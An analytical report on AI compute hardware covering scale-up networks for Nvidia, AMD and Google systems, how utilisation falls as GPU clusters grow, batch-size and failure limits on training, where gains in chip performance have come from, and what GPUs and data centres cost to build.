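Sources disagree about how soon customers will have Helios in quantity. Converge Digest lists it as in full production, with first shipments at the end of the third quarter of 2026. The Next Web expects only engineering samples in 2026 and mass production from the second quarter of 2027. Fierce Network reports that important network performance figures come from AMD's own simulations. Nvidia is further along with Vera Rubin. SiliconANGLE reports that the largest cloud companies brought it into production in about a month, half the time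 its predecessor took.

Google's pods are much larger, but some routes between their chips are longer than others. The TPU 8t, designed for training, uses a three-dimensional torus. In a pod of 8 × 8 × 16 chips, a message to the farthest chip travels halfway around the ring in each dimension, which takes 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops. This distance matters little when chips mostly exchange data with their neighbours, as in the training of dense models, which use all their weights for every token, but it adds delay for mixture-of-experts models.

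Google therefore gave the TPU 8i, which runs finished models, a different layout called Boardfly. Four chips share a board, eight boards form a group, and optical links connect up to 36 groups. This shortens the longest route between chips in a 1,024-chip system from 16 hops to seven. Gupta and Mugazambi say it reduces delay by up to 50 percent for work that involves a lot of communication.

A 9,600-chip pod has a peak of about 121 exaflops (1.21 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s) with 4-bit numbers, about the same as 48 Vera Rubin racks at their training speed. But a rack connects any pair of its 72 GPUs directly through a switch, which the pod's torus network can't do for 9,600 chips. The number of processors in a scale-up network is therefore not enough to judge how well it handles every way of dividing a model among them.

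### The reported delay of Nvidia's 144-GPU rack

Nvidia had planned to double the size of its scale-up network with Kyber, a rack for 144 Rubin Ultra GPUs. In July 2026, SemiAnalysis claimed that Kyber had slipped from 2027 to 2028. The Next Web's *Nvidia's Kyber AI rack slips to 2028* attributes the delay to a single part, the midplane, which is a multilayer circuit board that links the GPU trays. SemiAnalysis wrote that the midplane "remains challenging from a manufacturability standpoint".

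Kyber needs the midplane because its fast links use copper, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*. Copper carries such signals only over short distances, so engineers have to place the GPUs close together.

SemiAnalysis also reported that Nvidia had dropped its fallback, two existing racks joined into one system, after cloud customers objected to the awkward design. NVL576, a larger system with eight racks and optical links, would probably be late as well or appear only in small numbers. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, reported for SemiAnalysis that Nvidia had presented NVL576 in March, along with an NVL1152 for its next generation, Feynman.

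*PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline* (Li, 2026) reports that Nvidia denied the delay and said its product roadmap had not changed. This reply is ambiguous, as it was on the number of dies in Rubin Ultra, because Nvidia could release the GPU in 2027 as planned but sell it in racks of the present size. SemiAnalysis's explanation is specific and plausible, but it is still one firm's claim.

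If SemiAnalysis is right, Nvidia's customers can still build clusters as large as before by adding racks. But they would lose the option of spreading a layer or a set of experts over 144 GPUs joined by fast links, which matters most for very large mixture-of-experts models. Google and Huawei already offer larger scale-up networks, including Huawei's 384-processor CloudMatrix.

### How utilisation falls as GPUs are added

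Utilisation falls as clusters grow, but how quickly depends heavily on the model and on how developers divide it. *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues, 2024) measured the drop for a model with 7 billion weights, trained on H100s using sharded data parallelism, with the amount of work per GPU held constant. Going from 128 to 2,048 GPUs reduced the speed of each GPU by 37 percent, so 16 times as many GPUs did about ten times as much work per second.

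This is a hard case because every GPU repeatedly collects weights from all the others, and a small model requires little computation to overlap with that delay. Fernandez and colleagues found that a different mix of methods, with more tensor parallelism, worked better at large scale. The loss they measured is a reason for caution about one way of dividing a model, but it isn't a general rate.

Larger models have done better. Jiang, Lin and colleagues at ByteDance reported in *MegaScale* (2024) that a model with 175 billion weights reached 55 percent utilisation on 12,288 GPUs. Meta's run is more informative because the company published figures for the same model at two sizes:

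| Llama 3.1 405B | 8,192 GPUs | 16,384 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the model | 64 | 128 |
| Sequences per copy in each step | 32 | 16 |
| Speed per GPU | 430 teraflops | 400 teraflops |
| Utilisation | 43% | 41% |

Twice as many GPUs did 1.86 times as much work. Meta attributes the shortfall to the fixed batch size. With twice as many copies of the model, each had half as many sequences to feed into its pipeline, so GPUs sat idle for longer.

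Benchmarks from 2025 show a similar loss. In MLPerf Training, which the industry group MLCommons organises, companies train a given model to a set quality as fast as they can. Nvidia's best time for Llama 3.1 405B in the June round was 27.3 minutes, with 2,496 Blackwell GPUs. In November, it needed 18.8 minutes with 2,560 GPUs and 10 minutes with 5,120. In the November round, doubling the GPUs thus made training 1.88 times as fast, or 94 percent of the ideal. Between the rounds, better software and a switch to 4-bit arithmetic cut the time by almost a third on nearly the same number of GPUs. Developers can therefore gain much more speed from such improvements than they lose to imperfect scaling when they double the GPUs.

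Runs of a few minutes provide little evidence about failures over several months, and vendors tune their systems carefully for the benchmark. Still, in both Meta's long run and Nvidia's short ones, doubling the number of GPUs at this scale slowed each GPU by about 6 or 7 percent. If every further doubling slowed each GPU by 7 percent, going from 16,384 GPUs to two million would leave each with 60 percent of its speed. The slowdown could be greater if the batch stayed the same size.

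Gupta and Mugazambi write that a network of 134,000 TPU 8t chips has nearly linear scaling and that Google's software can train on more than a million chips. They give no utilisation figures for either size.

### Limits that faster links can't remove

Developers can usually use more copies of a model only if they make the batch larger, and beyond some size a larger batch helps little. Each training step uses a batch of text to estimate the best direction in which to change the weights. More text makes the estimate less noisy, but once it is fairly accurate, the extra text is mostly redundant.

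McCandlish, Kaplan and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, expressed this with a critical batch size, B_crit. Training to a given quality with batch size B then takes roughly

**steps = S_min × (1 + B_crit/B)**

**data processed = E_min × (1 + B/B_crit)**

S_min is the smallest number of steps, and E_min the smallest amount of data, that training can take. At the critical batch size, both the steps and the data are twice their minimum. With a batch four times as large, the number of steps falls by 37.5 percent, but the amount of data processed is 2.5 times as large. Extra GPUs can process this data in parallel, but most of their work is wasted.

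Training steps have to run one after another because each starts from the weights the last one produced. This makes them the serial part of training in the sense of Amdahl's law. Within a step, data has to pass forwards and backwards through every layer, and each exchange between GPUs takes at least a few microseconds, however little data it carries.

Meta's run used 15.6 trillion tokens and, for most of training, about 16 million per step. If every step used that many, the run would take about a million steps, and finishing in 90 days would allow eight seconds for each. Starting from these figures, the table shows how much time is left when a developer increases total computation by raising the number of weights and tokens by equal factors, assuming the model has 200 layers. It first keeps the batch size the same, then lets it grow with the square root of the number of tokens.

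| Total computation | Time per step, same batch | Time per layer and pass | Time per step, growing batch | Time per layer and pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10²⁹ operations | 0.08 s | 0.2 ms | 0.8 s | 2 ms |
| 4 × 10³¹ operations | 0.008 s | 0.02 ms | 0.25 s | 0.6 ms |

If each layer had only 0.02 milliseconds, a few exchanges between GPUs would leave no time for arithmetic. With the growing batch, the same run has about 30 times as long for each layer.

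Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modelled these effects in more detail in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024). They estimated that, for three-month runs, moving data would begin to reduce utilisation substantially above about 10²⁸ operations, roughly a hundred times the largest run at the time, and would make runs above about 10³¹ operations impossible even at low utilisation. They also noted that larger batches, or models with fewer and wider layers, could allow much larger runs.

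Later studies have revised the assumption about batch size. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (Zhang, Morwani et al., 2024) and *Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey et al., 2025) both found that the critical batch size grows mainly with the amount of training data and hardly with the size of the model. In both, it grew with roughly the square root of the data, as in the right-hand columns of the table. This makes the 2024 limits less firm, particularly for developers who train on a lot of data. But both studies used models with at most a few billion weights, so applying their results to runs thousands of times larger is a long extrapolation. Neither study recalculated the limits of 10²⁸ and 10³¹ operations.

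Failures are a more immediate problem. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. At the same failure rate per GPU, a job on a million GPUs would stop every three minutes.

Developers regularly save a copy of the training state, called a checkpoint, so that they don't have to start again from the beginning after a failure. If saving takes a time c and failures are a time M apart on average, the best interval between checkpoints is about √(2cM), and the share of time lost is about √(2c/M). When saving takes 10 seconds, the share lost is 4 percent with a failure every three hours and 33 percent with one every three minutes. The formula leaves out the time to restart. If restarting also took three minutes, the job on a million GPUs would make almost no progress.

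Large jobs therefore need to keep running when a part fails. Meta kept its GPUs training more than 90 percent of the time. Google aims for over 97 percent with the TPU 8t, partly by detecting faulty links and sending data around them, according to NAND Research. Developers can also keep spare GPUs ready or let the other copies of the model continue while one recovers.

### Why serving a model is easier to spread out

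A company that serves a finished model to users can run many separate copies. Canakci and colleagues compare the 16,000 GPUs that trained Llama 3.1 405B with the eight needed to run it. The training cluster could run about 2,000 copies, which wouldn't need to exchange gradients or wait for one another. Twice as many copies can serve about twice as many users, and when a GPU fails, only the copy running on it stops.

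Within one copy, communication delays can matter more than in training, because each token has to pass through all the layers before the model can start the next. If Llama's GPUs combine results twice in each of 126 layers and each exchange takes 10 microseconds, communication alone takes 2.5 milliseconds per token. No user could then get more than 400 tokens per second by this method, even if the arithmetic took no time. The shorter routes in Google's TPU 8i pods reduce such delays.

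Larger scale-up networks also help serve mixture-of-experts models, because splitting the experts among more GPUs leaves each GPU more memory for users' conversations. The useful network size depends on the model, and beyond that size a company gains more by starting another copy of the model.

Part of training now resembles serving, because in reinforcement learning copies of a model produce many attempts at a task. Training then makes the successful ones more likely. The copies can work separately, but they need new weights from time to time. Google designed the TPU 8i for this work as well as for serving users.

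### Many small GPUs instead of a few large ones

Canakci and colleagues at Microsoft Research propose going against the trend towards larger packages by replacing each large GPU with several "Lite-GPUs", each with one small die, connected by optical links. In their main example, four Lite-GPUs replace one H100. Each has 20 gigabytes of memory and a quarter of the H100's arithmetic throughput.

They estimate that a die a quarter the size of the H100's would have 1.8 times the yield and cut manufacturing cost by almost half. The simple yield model gives the same yield ratio at 0.1 defects per cm². The real saving would be smaller, because Nvidia can already sell dies with some faulty SMs.

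Four small dies also have twice the total edge of one large die, which leaves room for twice as many connections to memory and other GPUs. The smaller dies are easier to cool, so they could run at higher clock speeds, perhaps with air instead of liquid. An operator could slow down or switch off individual Lite-GPUs to match demand, and the failure of one would remove less capacity.

The main drawback is that data which used to stay inside a package now has to cross a network. According to the formula for the divided matrix, using four times as many GPUs halves the work done per number received, so the links need twice the bandwidth for the same amount of arithmetic. Copper links are unlikely to provide this over the distances involved. Canakci and colleagues rely on co-packaged optics, which puts the parts that convert electrical signals into light within millimetres of the chip. They expect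 it to raise the bandwidth between packages by a factor of 10 to 100 within a decade, over distances of tens of metres.

They tested the idea by modeling the performance of up to eight H100s or 32 Lite-GPUs running three language models with 70, 175 and 405 billion weights. The first token had to arrive within a second and each later one within 50 milliseconds. Lite-GPUs with a quarter of the H100's capabilities did worse as the models grew. Doubling the network bandwidth made up the difference for processing prompts. Lite-GPUs with twice the memory bandwidth overtook the H100 for writing answers.

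These results show that the design could work, but not that it would be cheaper. The model is based on the assumption that calculation, memory access and communication can overlap within each stage. Canakci and colleagues leave the total cost of operation to later research. They expect the network to cost much less than the design would save on GPUs, but acknowledge that it could become a bottleneck in larger systems. The network would also use more power. They suggest optical circuit switches, which set up a direct path between two GPUs instead of forwarding separate packets of data, and say these are over 50 percent more energy-efficient than ordinary switches.

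Software would also have to change, because when one GPU in a group fails today, the whole copy of the model usually goes offline. Smaller GPUs limit the damage only if a spare can take over quickly. A model that fits on one H100 might need four Lite-GPUs, and work that needs a lot of memory in one place would run worse. Serving would be easier to start with than training, since a copy on 32 Lite-GPUs is still tiny compared with a training run. A training run that used 16,000 H100s would need 64,000 Lite-GPUs for the same peak arithmetic, with more traffic between them and the same limits on batch size and steps.

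## How much of AI hardware growth has come from adding silicon

Between 2019 and early 2025, about half of the growth in the largest AI systems came from using more chips and about half from better ones. Since then, part of the improvement in each chip has come from added silicon, because Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs have two full-size dies while the H100 has one.

Of the six factors of system performance, packages, dies per package and area per die give the amount of silicon, and the other three determine how much work each square millimetre does. Because the factors multiply, their contributions add up only on a logarithmic scale:

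**share of growth = log(growth of one factor) / log(total growth)**

If a system becomes eight times as fast because it has twice as many GPUs and each is four times as fast, the extra GPUs account for log 2 / log 8, or a third, of the growth.

### From the H100 to the B200

Nvidia announced the H100 in March 2022 and the B200 two years later. The H100 has 80 billion transistors on one die, and the B200 has 208 billion across two, or 1.3 times as many per die. Peak 16-bit performance rose from 989 to 2,250 trillion FLOP/s, a factor of 2.27 per package but only 1.14 per die. On the logarithmic scale, the second die accounts for 84 percent of the gain. Without it, 16-bit performance would have grown by about 7 percent a year.

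Patel and Nishball (2024), in *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis*, attribute the small gain per die partly to the lack of a new manufacturing node. Nvidia had only a version of the H100's process with a 6 percent optical shrink. It fit more transistors into the same area partly by designing the chip's layout and tuning the process together.

The result also depends on how much power each GPU gets. Nvidia planned several versions of the same two-die GPU, including a B100 that fits servers built for the H100 and a faster version for its liquid-cooled GB200 racks. The table compares each version with the H100, using a die area of 814 mm² for the H100 and about 1,600 mm² for the others. The 1,200 watts for the GB200 follow from Patel and Nishball's figure for its performance per watt.

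| | B100 | B200 | GPU in GB200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power (H100: 700 W) | 700 W | 1,000 W | about 1,200 W |
| 16-bit teraflops (H100: 989) | 1,750 | 2,250 | 2,500 |
| Gain per package | 1.77× | 2.27× | 2.53× |
| Gain per die | 0.88× | 1.14× | 1.26× |
| Gain per mm² | 0.90× | 1.16× | 1.29× |
| Gain per watt | 1.77× | 1.59× | 1.47× |

Each die in the B100 delivers 88 percent of an H100's performance on half the power. Adding silicon can save energy as well as increase speed, because two dies running slowly need less power than one die running fast to do the same work. Running each die faster gets more performance from each square millimetre, but the gain per watt is smaller.

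The number of SMs barely reflects the B200's second die. The H100 has 132 working SMs and the B200 has 148, only 12 percent more, but each B200 SM does about twice as many 16-bit operations per second.

### How number formats and sparsity change the headline

On the H100 and B200, halving the number of bits per value doubles peak performance. Nvidia also quotes many figures "with sparsity", which doubles them again. Sparsity requires two of every four weights to be zero, so that the GPU can skip them. Figures without sparsity are called dense.

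Data sheets therefore need some conversion. NVIDIA lists 36 petaflops of 16-bit performance for a board with eight B200s. Dividing by eight, and by two for sparsity, gives the 2.25 petaflops used above. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA HGX B200 180GB 1000W GPU* gives dense and sparse figures side by side, which makes it possible to compare the B200 with the H100 in several ways:

| What the comparison uses | H100 | B200 | Apparent gain |
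|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit dense for both | 0.99 petaflops | 2.25 petaflops | 2.3× |
| Smallest format of each, dense | 1.98 (8-bit) | 9 (4-bit) | 4.5× |
| 16-bit dense against 4-bit dense | 0.99 | 9 | 9× |
| 16-bit dense against 4-bit sparse | 0.99 | 18 | 18× |

Developers gain from lower-precision numbers if their models work equally well with them. The gain from sparsity is more doubtful. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) write in *NVIDIA GTC 2025* that "no one uses" it, and they treat the dense figure as the one that matters in practice.

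Nvidia advertised a 30-fold gain for Blackwell in running large models, more than any of these ratios. According to Patel and Nishball, Nvidia compared the new GPUs using 4-bit numbers with the old ones using 8-bit numbers. It also split each matrix across 64 of the old GPUs, whose fast links connect only eight. Much of the gain therefore came from the number format and from fast links that connect more GPUs.

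### One generation earlier and two later

The step from the A100 to the H100 was very different. The next table breaks down the 16-bit gains of three generations. It uses AnandTech's figures for the A100, NVIDIA's data sheet for Rubin's performance, and HWCooling's estimate of about 800 mm² for each Rubin die.

| Factor | A100 to H100 | H100 to B200 | B200 to Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute dies per package | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
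| Area per die | 0.99 | 0.98 | about 1.00 |
| Transistors per area | 1.50 | 1.32 | about 1.62 |
| 16-bit operations per transistor per second | 2.15 | 0.87 | about 1.10 |
| 16-bit performance per package | 3.17 | 2.27 | 1.78 |

The H100 is more than three times as fast as the A100, on a slightly smaller die. NVIDIA attributes this to 22 percent more SMs, twice as much matrix arithmetic per SM per cycle and a clock about 1.3 times as fast, which multiply to about 3.2. The speedup also required more power, which rose from 400 to 700 watts.

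Nvidia also achieved Rubin's gain of 1.78 times without enlarging its two compute dies, mainly by moving to a denser process. But Rubin does have extra silicon in two separate dies for external links, which Patel and colleagues expected to free 20 to 30 percent of the area on the main dies. Nvidia's data sheet lists 12 chips per GPU, which is consistent with two compute dies, two link dies and eight memory stacks. If the 336 billion transistors include those on the link dies, the table overstates the gain in density and understates the gain per transistor.

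Rubin's 16-bit performance also understates its overall improvement. Dense 8-bit performance rose 3.9 times, from 4.5 to 17.5 petaflops, and dense 4-bit performance rose by the same factor, from 9 to 35. Nvidia clearly designed Rubin around low-precision arithmetic. If Rubin draws 1,800 watts, as Patel and colleagues estimate, it does about twice as much 4-bit work per watt as the B200 but no more 16-bit work.

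SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026) reports that Nvidia promised 50 petaflops with 4-bit numbers, five times as much as Blackwell. Patel and colleagues had earlier described the 50 petaflops as dense, while HWCooling assumed that sparsity doubled the figure, as it usually does, and put the dense figure at 25. Nvidia's data sheet now lists 50 petaflops sparse and 35 dense. Nvidia describes Blackwell's 10 petaflops as dense, so the like-for-like gain is 3.5 times.

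Between Blackwell and Rubin, Nvidia also released Blackwell Ultra, which raised dense 4-bit performance to 15 petaflops on the same amount of silicon. Nvidia replaced many of the circuits for 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists need but AI developers rarely do, with circuits for 4-bit and 6-bit numbers. It can repeat this only while there are 64-bit circuits left to replace.

### The trend for single chips

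Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI hardware, finds that the 16-bit performance of AI chips has grown by 36 percent a year, doubling every 2.3 years. Epoch counts a package as one chip, so adding a second die to a package counts as an improvement in chip performance.

In Epoch AI's data, the performance of Nvidia's leading GPU grew from about 125 teraflops in June 2017 (the V100) to 2,500 in August 2025 (the B300), or 44 percent a year. Performance per die grew 33 percent a year. These figures include tensor cores, the circuits that Nvidia added for matrix multiplication.

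The 36 percent trend is less consistent on this point. Epoch AI's general 16-bit series lists the H100 at 130 teraflops, its speed without tensor cores, but the B200 at 2,200, its speed with them. This makes recent growth look much faster than it was. Epoch AI's separate tensor-core series compares the two chips on the same basis.

Chips improve more slowly if one excludes the gains from specialised circuits and number formats. Raw operations per second grow by around 20 percent a year, according to Epoch AI's introduction to its hardware database. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* estimates, from limited data, that tensor cores using 16-bit numbers are roughly ten times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

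Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has split the company's gains by cause. In Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, the peak speed of one GPU for running models rises about a thousandfold from the K20X of 2012 to the H100. An updated talk, Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, adds the B200:

| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller number formats | 16× | 32× |
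| More complex instructions | 12.5× | 12.5× |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5× | 3× |
| Sparsity | 2× | 2× |
| Die size | – | 2× |
| Product | 1,000× | 4,800× |

Dally rounds the last figure to 5,000. Up to the H100, formats and instructions together account for 77 percent of the growth on the logarithmic scale, and the manufacturing process accounts for 13 percent. In the step to the B200, by contrast, halving the number of bits and doubling the silicon each contributed a factor of two, the process contributed a factor of 1.2, and instructions and sparsity contributed no further gain.

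The small share credited to the manufacturing process, a factor of 2.5, can't include everything that smaller transistors made possible, because transistor density rose fourfold between the P100 of 2016 and the H100 alone. A tensor core does more work per instruction because it contains more multipliers, which take up transistors. If density had stayed at its 2012 level, Nvidia could not have achieved the full gains from number formats and instructions.

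### Which gains can happen again

Smaller number formats help because a multiplier's area shrinks faster than the number of bits it handles. Dally gives an area of 7,700 square micrometres for a 32-bit floating-point multiplier on an old 45 nm process and 1,640 for a 16-bit one, so halving the bits fits more than four times as many multipliers in the same area. But Nvidia has already gone from 32 bits to four, which can represent only 16 values, and two more halvings would leave a single bit.

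Engineers can still make better use of four bits. Dally shows that rounding to evenly spaced 4-bit integers can cause errors of up to 33 percent, compared with 9 percent for logarithmically spaced values. Giving each small group of numbers its own scale factor also reduces the error. These methods don't raise peak performance, but they let developers use 4-bit arithmetic for more of their work. Developers may therefore have yet to see much of the practical gain from formats that Nvidia's chips already support.

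Making instructions more complex can save little more energy. A GPU uses about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) to fetch and decode an instruction and collect its inputs. The arithmetic in a simple 16-bit multiply-and-add takes only 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead is 20 times the energy of the arithmetic. For an instruction that multiplies whole blocks of 8-bit numbers, the overhead is only 16 percent of the energy of the arithmetic. Removing that overhead entirely would cut the instruction's total energy by only about 14 percent.

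Sparsity doubled peak throughput once, and it could add more if models could work with fewer non-zero weights. For Rubin, NVIDIA describes a different method, which compresses intermediate results in attention so that the GPU can skip part of the later arithmetic. This helps with long texts but doesn't speed up every matrix multiplication.

Manufacturing is still improving, but transistor density at the leading edge now rises by only about a fifth per node. Chipmakers can also put more dies in each package, and TSMC plans packages with ten large compute dies. However, each doubling of compute by this method takes twice the silicon, which is not true of switching to a smaller number format.

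Dally expected in 2024 that better sparsity, formats and data movement would make hardware another ten times as efficient. That is a forecast by the supplier, and it is small next to the 1,250-fold gain in efficiency that he reports for the previous 12 years. (The gap between 1,250 and 5,000 implies that the power of one GPU rose fourfold.)

### More chips or better chips

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) provides the best public evidence on whole systems. It covers about 500 systems from 2019 to 2025, and its trends were fitted to the 57 that were among the world's ten fastest when they started operating. Peak 16-bit performance grew by a factor of 2.5 a year. The number of chips and the performance per chip each grew by a factor of 1.6 a year, with 90 percent confidence intervals of 1.5 to 1.8 and 1.5 to 1.7 respectively.

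Performance per chip grew faster in the largest systems than the 1.38 times a year that Pilz and colleagues cite for AI chips in general, probably because these systems use the best chips available.

Comparing the leading systems of January 2019 and March 2025 supports the roughly equal split but gives a lower growth rate. The first was Summit, a US government supercomputer with 27,648 V100s. The second was Colossus, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, with 200,000 H100s and H200s. Colossus has 7.2 times as many GPUs, each 7.9 times as fast, so it is about 57 times as fast as Summit. Over six years, that is growth of only 1.9 times a year. Summit was far ahead of most systems of its time, and Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that including systems from before 2019 would probably lower the estimated growth in chip numbers.

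Added dies explain little of the growth in performance per chip in this period. The V100 and H100 each have one die of about 815 mm², and Nvidia's single-die GPUs provided most of the performance in the dataset. However, the dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and includes little data on Google's TPUs.

Training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, has a third source of growth, because developers have also let their training runs last longer. Epoch AI estimated yearly trends for the largest models since 2018:

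| Source of growth | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | 41% |
| Longer runs | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | 27% |

Multiplied together, the three trends give growth by a factor of 3.6 a year. This is less than the 4.2 that Epoch AI measures directly, because some models lack data on some factors. The share of growth from more chips rises to 48 percent when the analysis covers the five largest models at a time instead of the ten largest. Utilisation contributed little, growing by a factor of about 1.1 a year among the 22 models with data.

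Leaving aside the length of training runs, the increase in the number of chips accounts for 60 percent of hardware growth in Epoch AI's estimate and half in Pilz and colleagues' data. The shares differ mostly because performance per chip grows more slowly in Epoch AI's estimate.

Longer runs can't contribute much more. Epoch AI argues that training for more than about nine months makes little economic sense, and expects the largest runs to reach that limit around 2027. If run lengths stopped growing, the number of chips would have to grow by a factor of 2.6 a year instead of 1.69 to keep the product of the three trends at 3.6.

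Since Blackwell, the split depends much more on whether one counts packages or silicon. If the number of packages in the largest systems had kept growing 1.6 times a year from the H100's announcement to Rubin's debut in January 2026, it would have grown sixfold over those 3.8 years. Performance per package rose fourfold in 16-bit arithmetic, so the added packages would account for 56 percent of the growth in total performance. Counting Rubin's second die as added silicon raises the share to 77 percent. In each GPU's smallest number format (8-bit for the H100 and 4-bit for Rubin), performance per package rose almost 18-fold, which lowers the share from silicon, including the second die, to 53 percent. Most of the disagreement over how fast chips are improving comes from whether people count packages or silicon and which number format they use.

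Google's recent growth in computing power also came mainly from adding chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, shipped about 65 percent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while their total computing power doubled. Each chip was thus about 1.2 times as powerful on average, and the larger number of chips accounts for 72 percent of the growth, though one quarter is too short to show a trend.

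### What peak performance leaves out

All of these figures count arithmetic, but a GPU that writes text for a few users spends most of its time reading memory. The next table shows how many operations each GPU can do in the time it takes to read one number, using its smallest dense format:

| GPU | Memory stacks | Memory bandwidth | Operations per number read |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (8-bit) | 5 | 3.4 TB/s | 580 |
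| B200 (4-bit) | 8 | 8 TB/s | 560 |
| Rubin (4-bit) | 8 | 19.2 TB/s | 910 |

From the H100 to the B200, memory bandwidth kept pace with arithmetic throughput, partly because Nvidia added memory stacks. Bandwidth grew by a factor of 2.35, the product of a 1.6-fold increase in the number of stacks and a 1.47-fold increase in the speed of each. Rubin's bandwidth increase over the B200 comes entirely from faster stacks, but its 4-bit arithmetic throughput has grown more. By the earlier estimate of two operations per weight for each user, a company would need about 455 simultaneous users to keep Rubin's arithmetic units busy, compared with 280 for the B200.

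NVIDIA's own sources give different bandwidths for Rubin. The data sheet lists 19.2 TB/s for memory and 3 TB/s for the scale-up links, while the company's article on the architecture lists up to 22 TB/s for memory and 3.6 TB/s for the links. Using 22 TB/s would lower the last figure in the table to about 800.

Software can improve real performance without new hardware, and peak performance figures don't include these gains. Dally reported in a 2023 talk that better software alone made A100s up to 2.5 times as fast on the MLPerf training benchmarks within two and a half years.

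Measuring only computing power can understate growth in the capacity to run AI agents, which generate a lot of text. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index also accounts for memory and the links between chips. By that measure, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

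## What it costs to grow by adding chips

When Nvidia fits more transistors into the same area, buyers get more computing from the same amount of silicon. When a company adds a GPU, it pays for the silicon, the memory and the packaging all over again. Growth by addition therefore raises the bill as fast as the computing power, unless each unit gets cheaper:

**growth in computing power = growth in spending × growth in performance per dollar**

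At constant prices, ten times the computing power costs ten times as much. If performance per dollar doubles in the meantime, it costs five times as much.

### What a B200 costs to make

Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* breaks down the cost of the two-die GPU. The last row of the table is the total minus the other items.

| Part | Estimated cost | Share |
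|---|---|---|
| 192 GB of HBM | $2,900 | 45% |
| Packaging | $1,100 | 17% |
| Dies and memory lost in failed packages | about $1,000 | 16% |
| Two compute dies | $900 | 14% |
| Power parts, board, assembly and testing | about $500 | 8% |

The compute dies are cheap. Epoch AI assumes that a processed wafer costs $17,000 and that 40 to 70 percent of the dies work, most likely 60 percent. A wafer has room for about 65 dies of 800 mm². If 60 percent of them work, the wafer yields 39 good dies at about $440 each.

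A second die therefore adds little cost by itself, but it needs more memory and a larger package. Tom's Hardware cites a Raymond James analyst's estimates that an H100 costs about $3,100 to make and a B200 about $6,000. The B200 does 2.27 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as the H100 but, by these estimates, costs 1.94 times as much to make, so Nvidia gets only 17 percent more performance per dollar of production cost.

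Packaging losses are the least certain item, ranging from $420 to $1,700. Epoch AI assumes that 65 to 95 percent of packages work. TSMC now reports yields of over 98 percent for several products. At those yields, the loss would drop below $100 and the whole GPU would cost about $5,500.

### How much room the margin leaves

Buyers reportedly pay $30,000 to $40,000 for a B200, about five times its production cost. This range comes from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who later said that prices would vary because Nvidia would not sell the chip alone. Epoch AI puts the chip's gross margin, the share of the price left after production costs, at around 80 percent. Nvidia's overall margin is lower, about 73 percent. Most Blackwell revenue comes from servers and racks, whose other components probably have lower margins.

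So prices could fall a long way without better technology. The next table starts from a price of $35,000 and a production cost of $6,400.

| Gross margin on the chip | Price | Performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 82% | $35,000 | 1× |
| 73% | $23,700 | 1.5× |
| 50% | $12,800 | 2.7× |
| 0% | $6,400 | 5.5× |

Nvidia could not sell at production cost for long, because production cost excludes research, software and the company's other expenses. Huang put the development cost of its modern GPU architectures at more than $10 billion. Dividing $10 billion among the 4.5 to 5 million Blackwell GPUs in Epoch AI's packaging estimate adds only $2,000 to $2,200 to the cost of each, so most of the margin would remain.

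According to Patel and Nishball, most of the price increase from the A100 to the H100 came from "opportunistically high margins", and the older A100 was the better value for running models. They expected Nvidia to price Blackwell more cautiously because buyers could turn to existing H100s, AMD's GPUs or the cloud companies' own chips. Cutting the margin from 82 percent to 50 percent would improve performance per dollar about as much as two and a half years of progress at the recent rate, but such a cut can happen only once.

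### The server, the network and the building

A GPU also needs a server, a network, cooling and a building, which Epoch AI's component costs exclude. Companies rarely publish these costs per GPU, but the cost per gigawatt of data centre allows a rough estimate.

S&P Global (2026) cites a capital cost of $25 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt, as of September 2025. If each GPU accounts for 2 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, a gigawatt supports 500,000 GPUs, and the capital cost is $50,000 to $60,000 per GPU. With $35,000 going to the GPU itself, $15,000 to $25,000 is left for everything else.

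A recent deal points to higher costs, so the S&P figure may be too low for current projects or may not cover the same things. Epoch AI identified nearly $50 billion of debt that finances computing capacity for Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. About $35 billion of it pays for TPU systems with a combined power of more than one gigawatt, which leaves up to $15 billion for the data centres. Per 2 kilowatts, that is up to $70,000 for the systems and up to $30,000 for the data centres.

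Alphabet, Google's parent company, reports a similar split. In the third quarter of 2026, about 65 percent of its spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and network equipment, and the other 35 percent went to data centres, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Alphabet therefore spent about 54 cents on data centres for every dollar it spent on equipment.

Because of these costs, a fall in chip prices lowers the total by a smaller percentage. If a GPU dropped from $35,000 to $12,800 and the rest still cost $25,000, the GPU would be 63 percent cheaper, but the total would fall by 37 percent.

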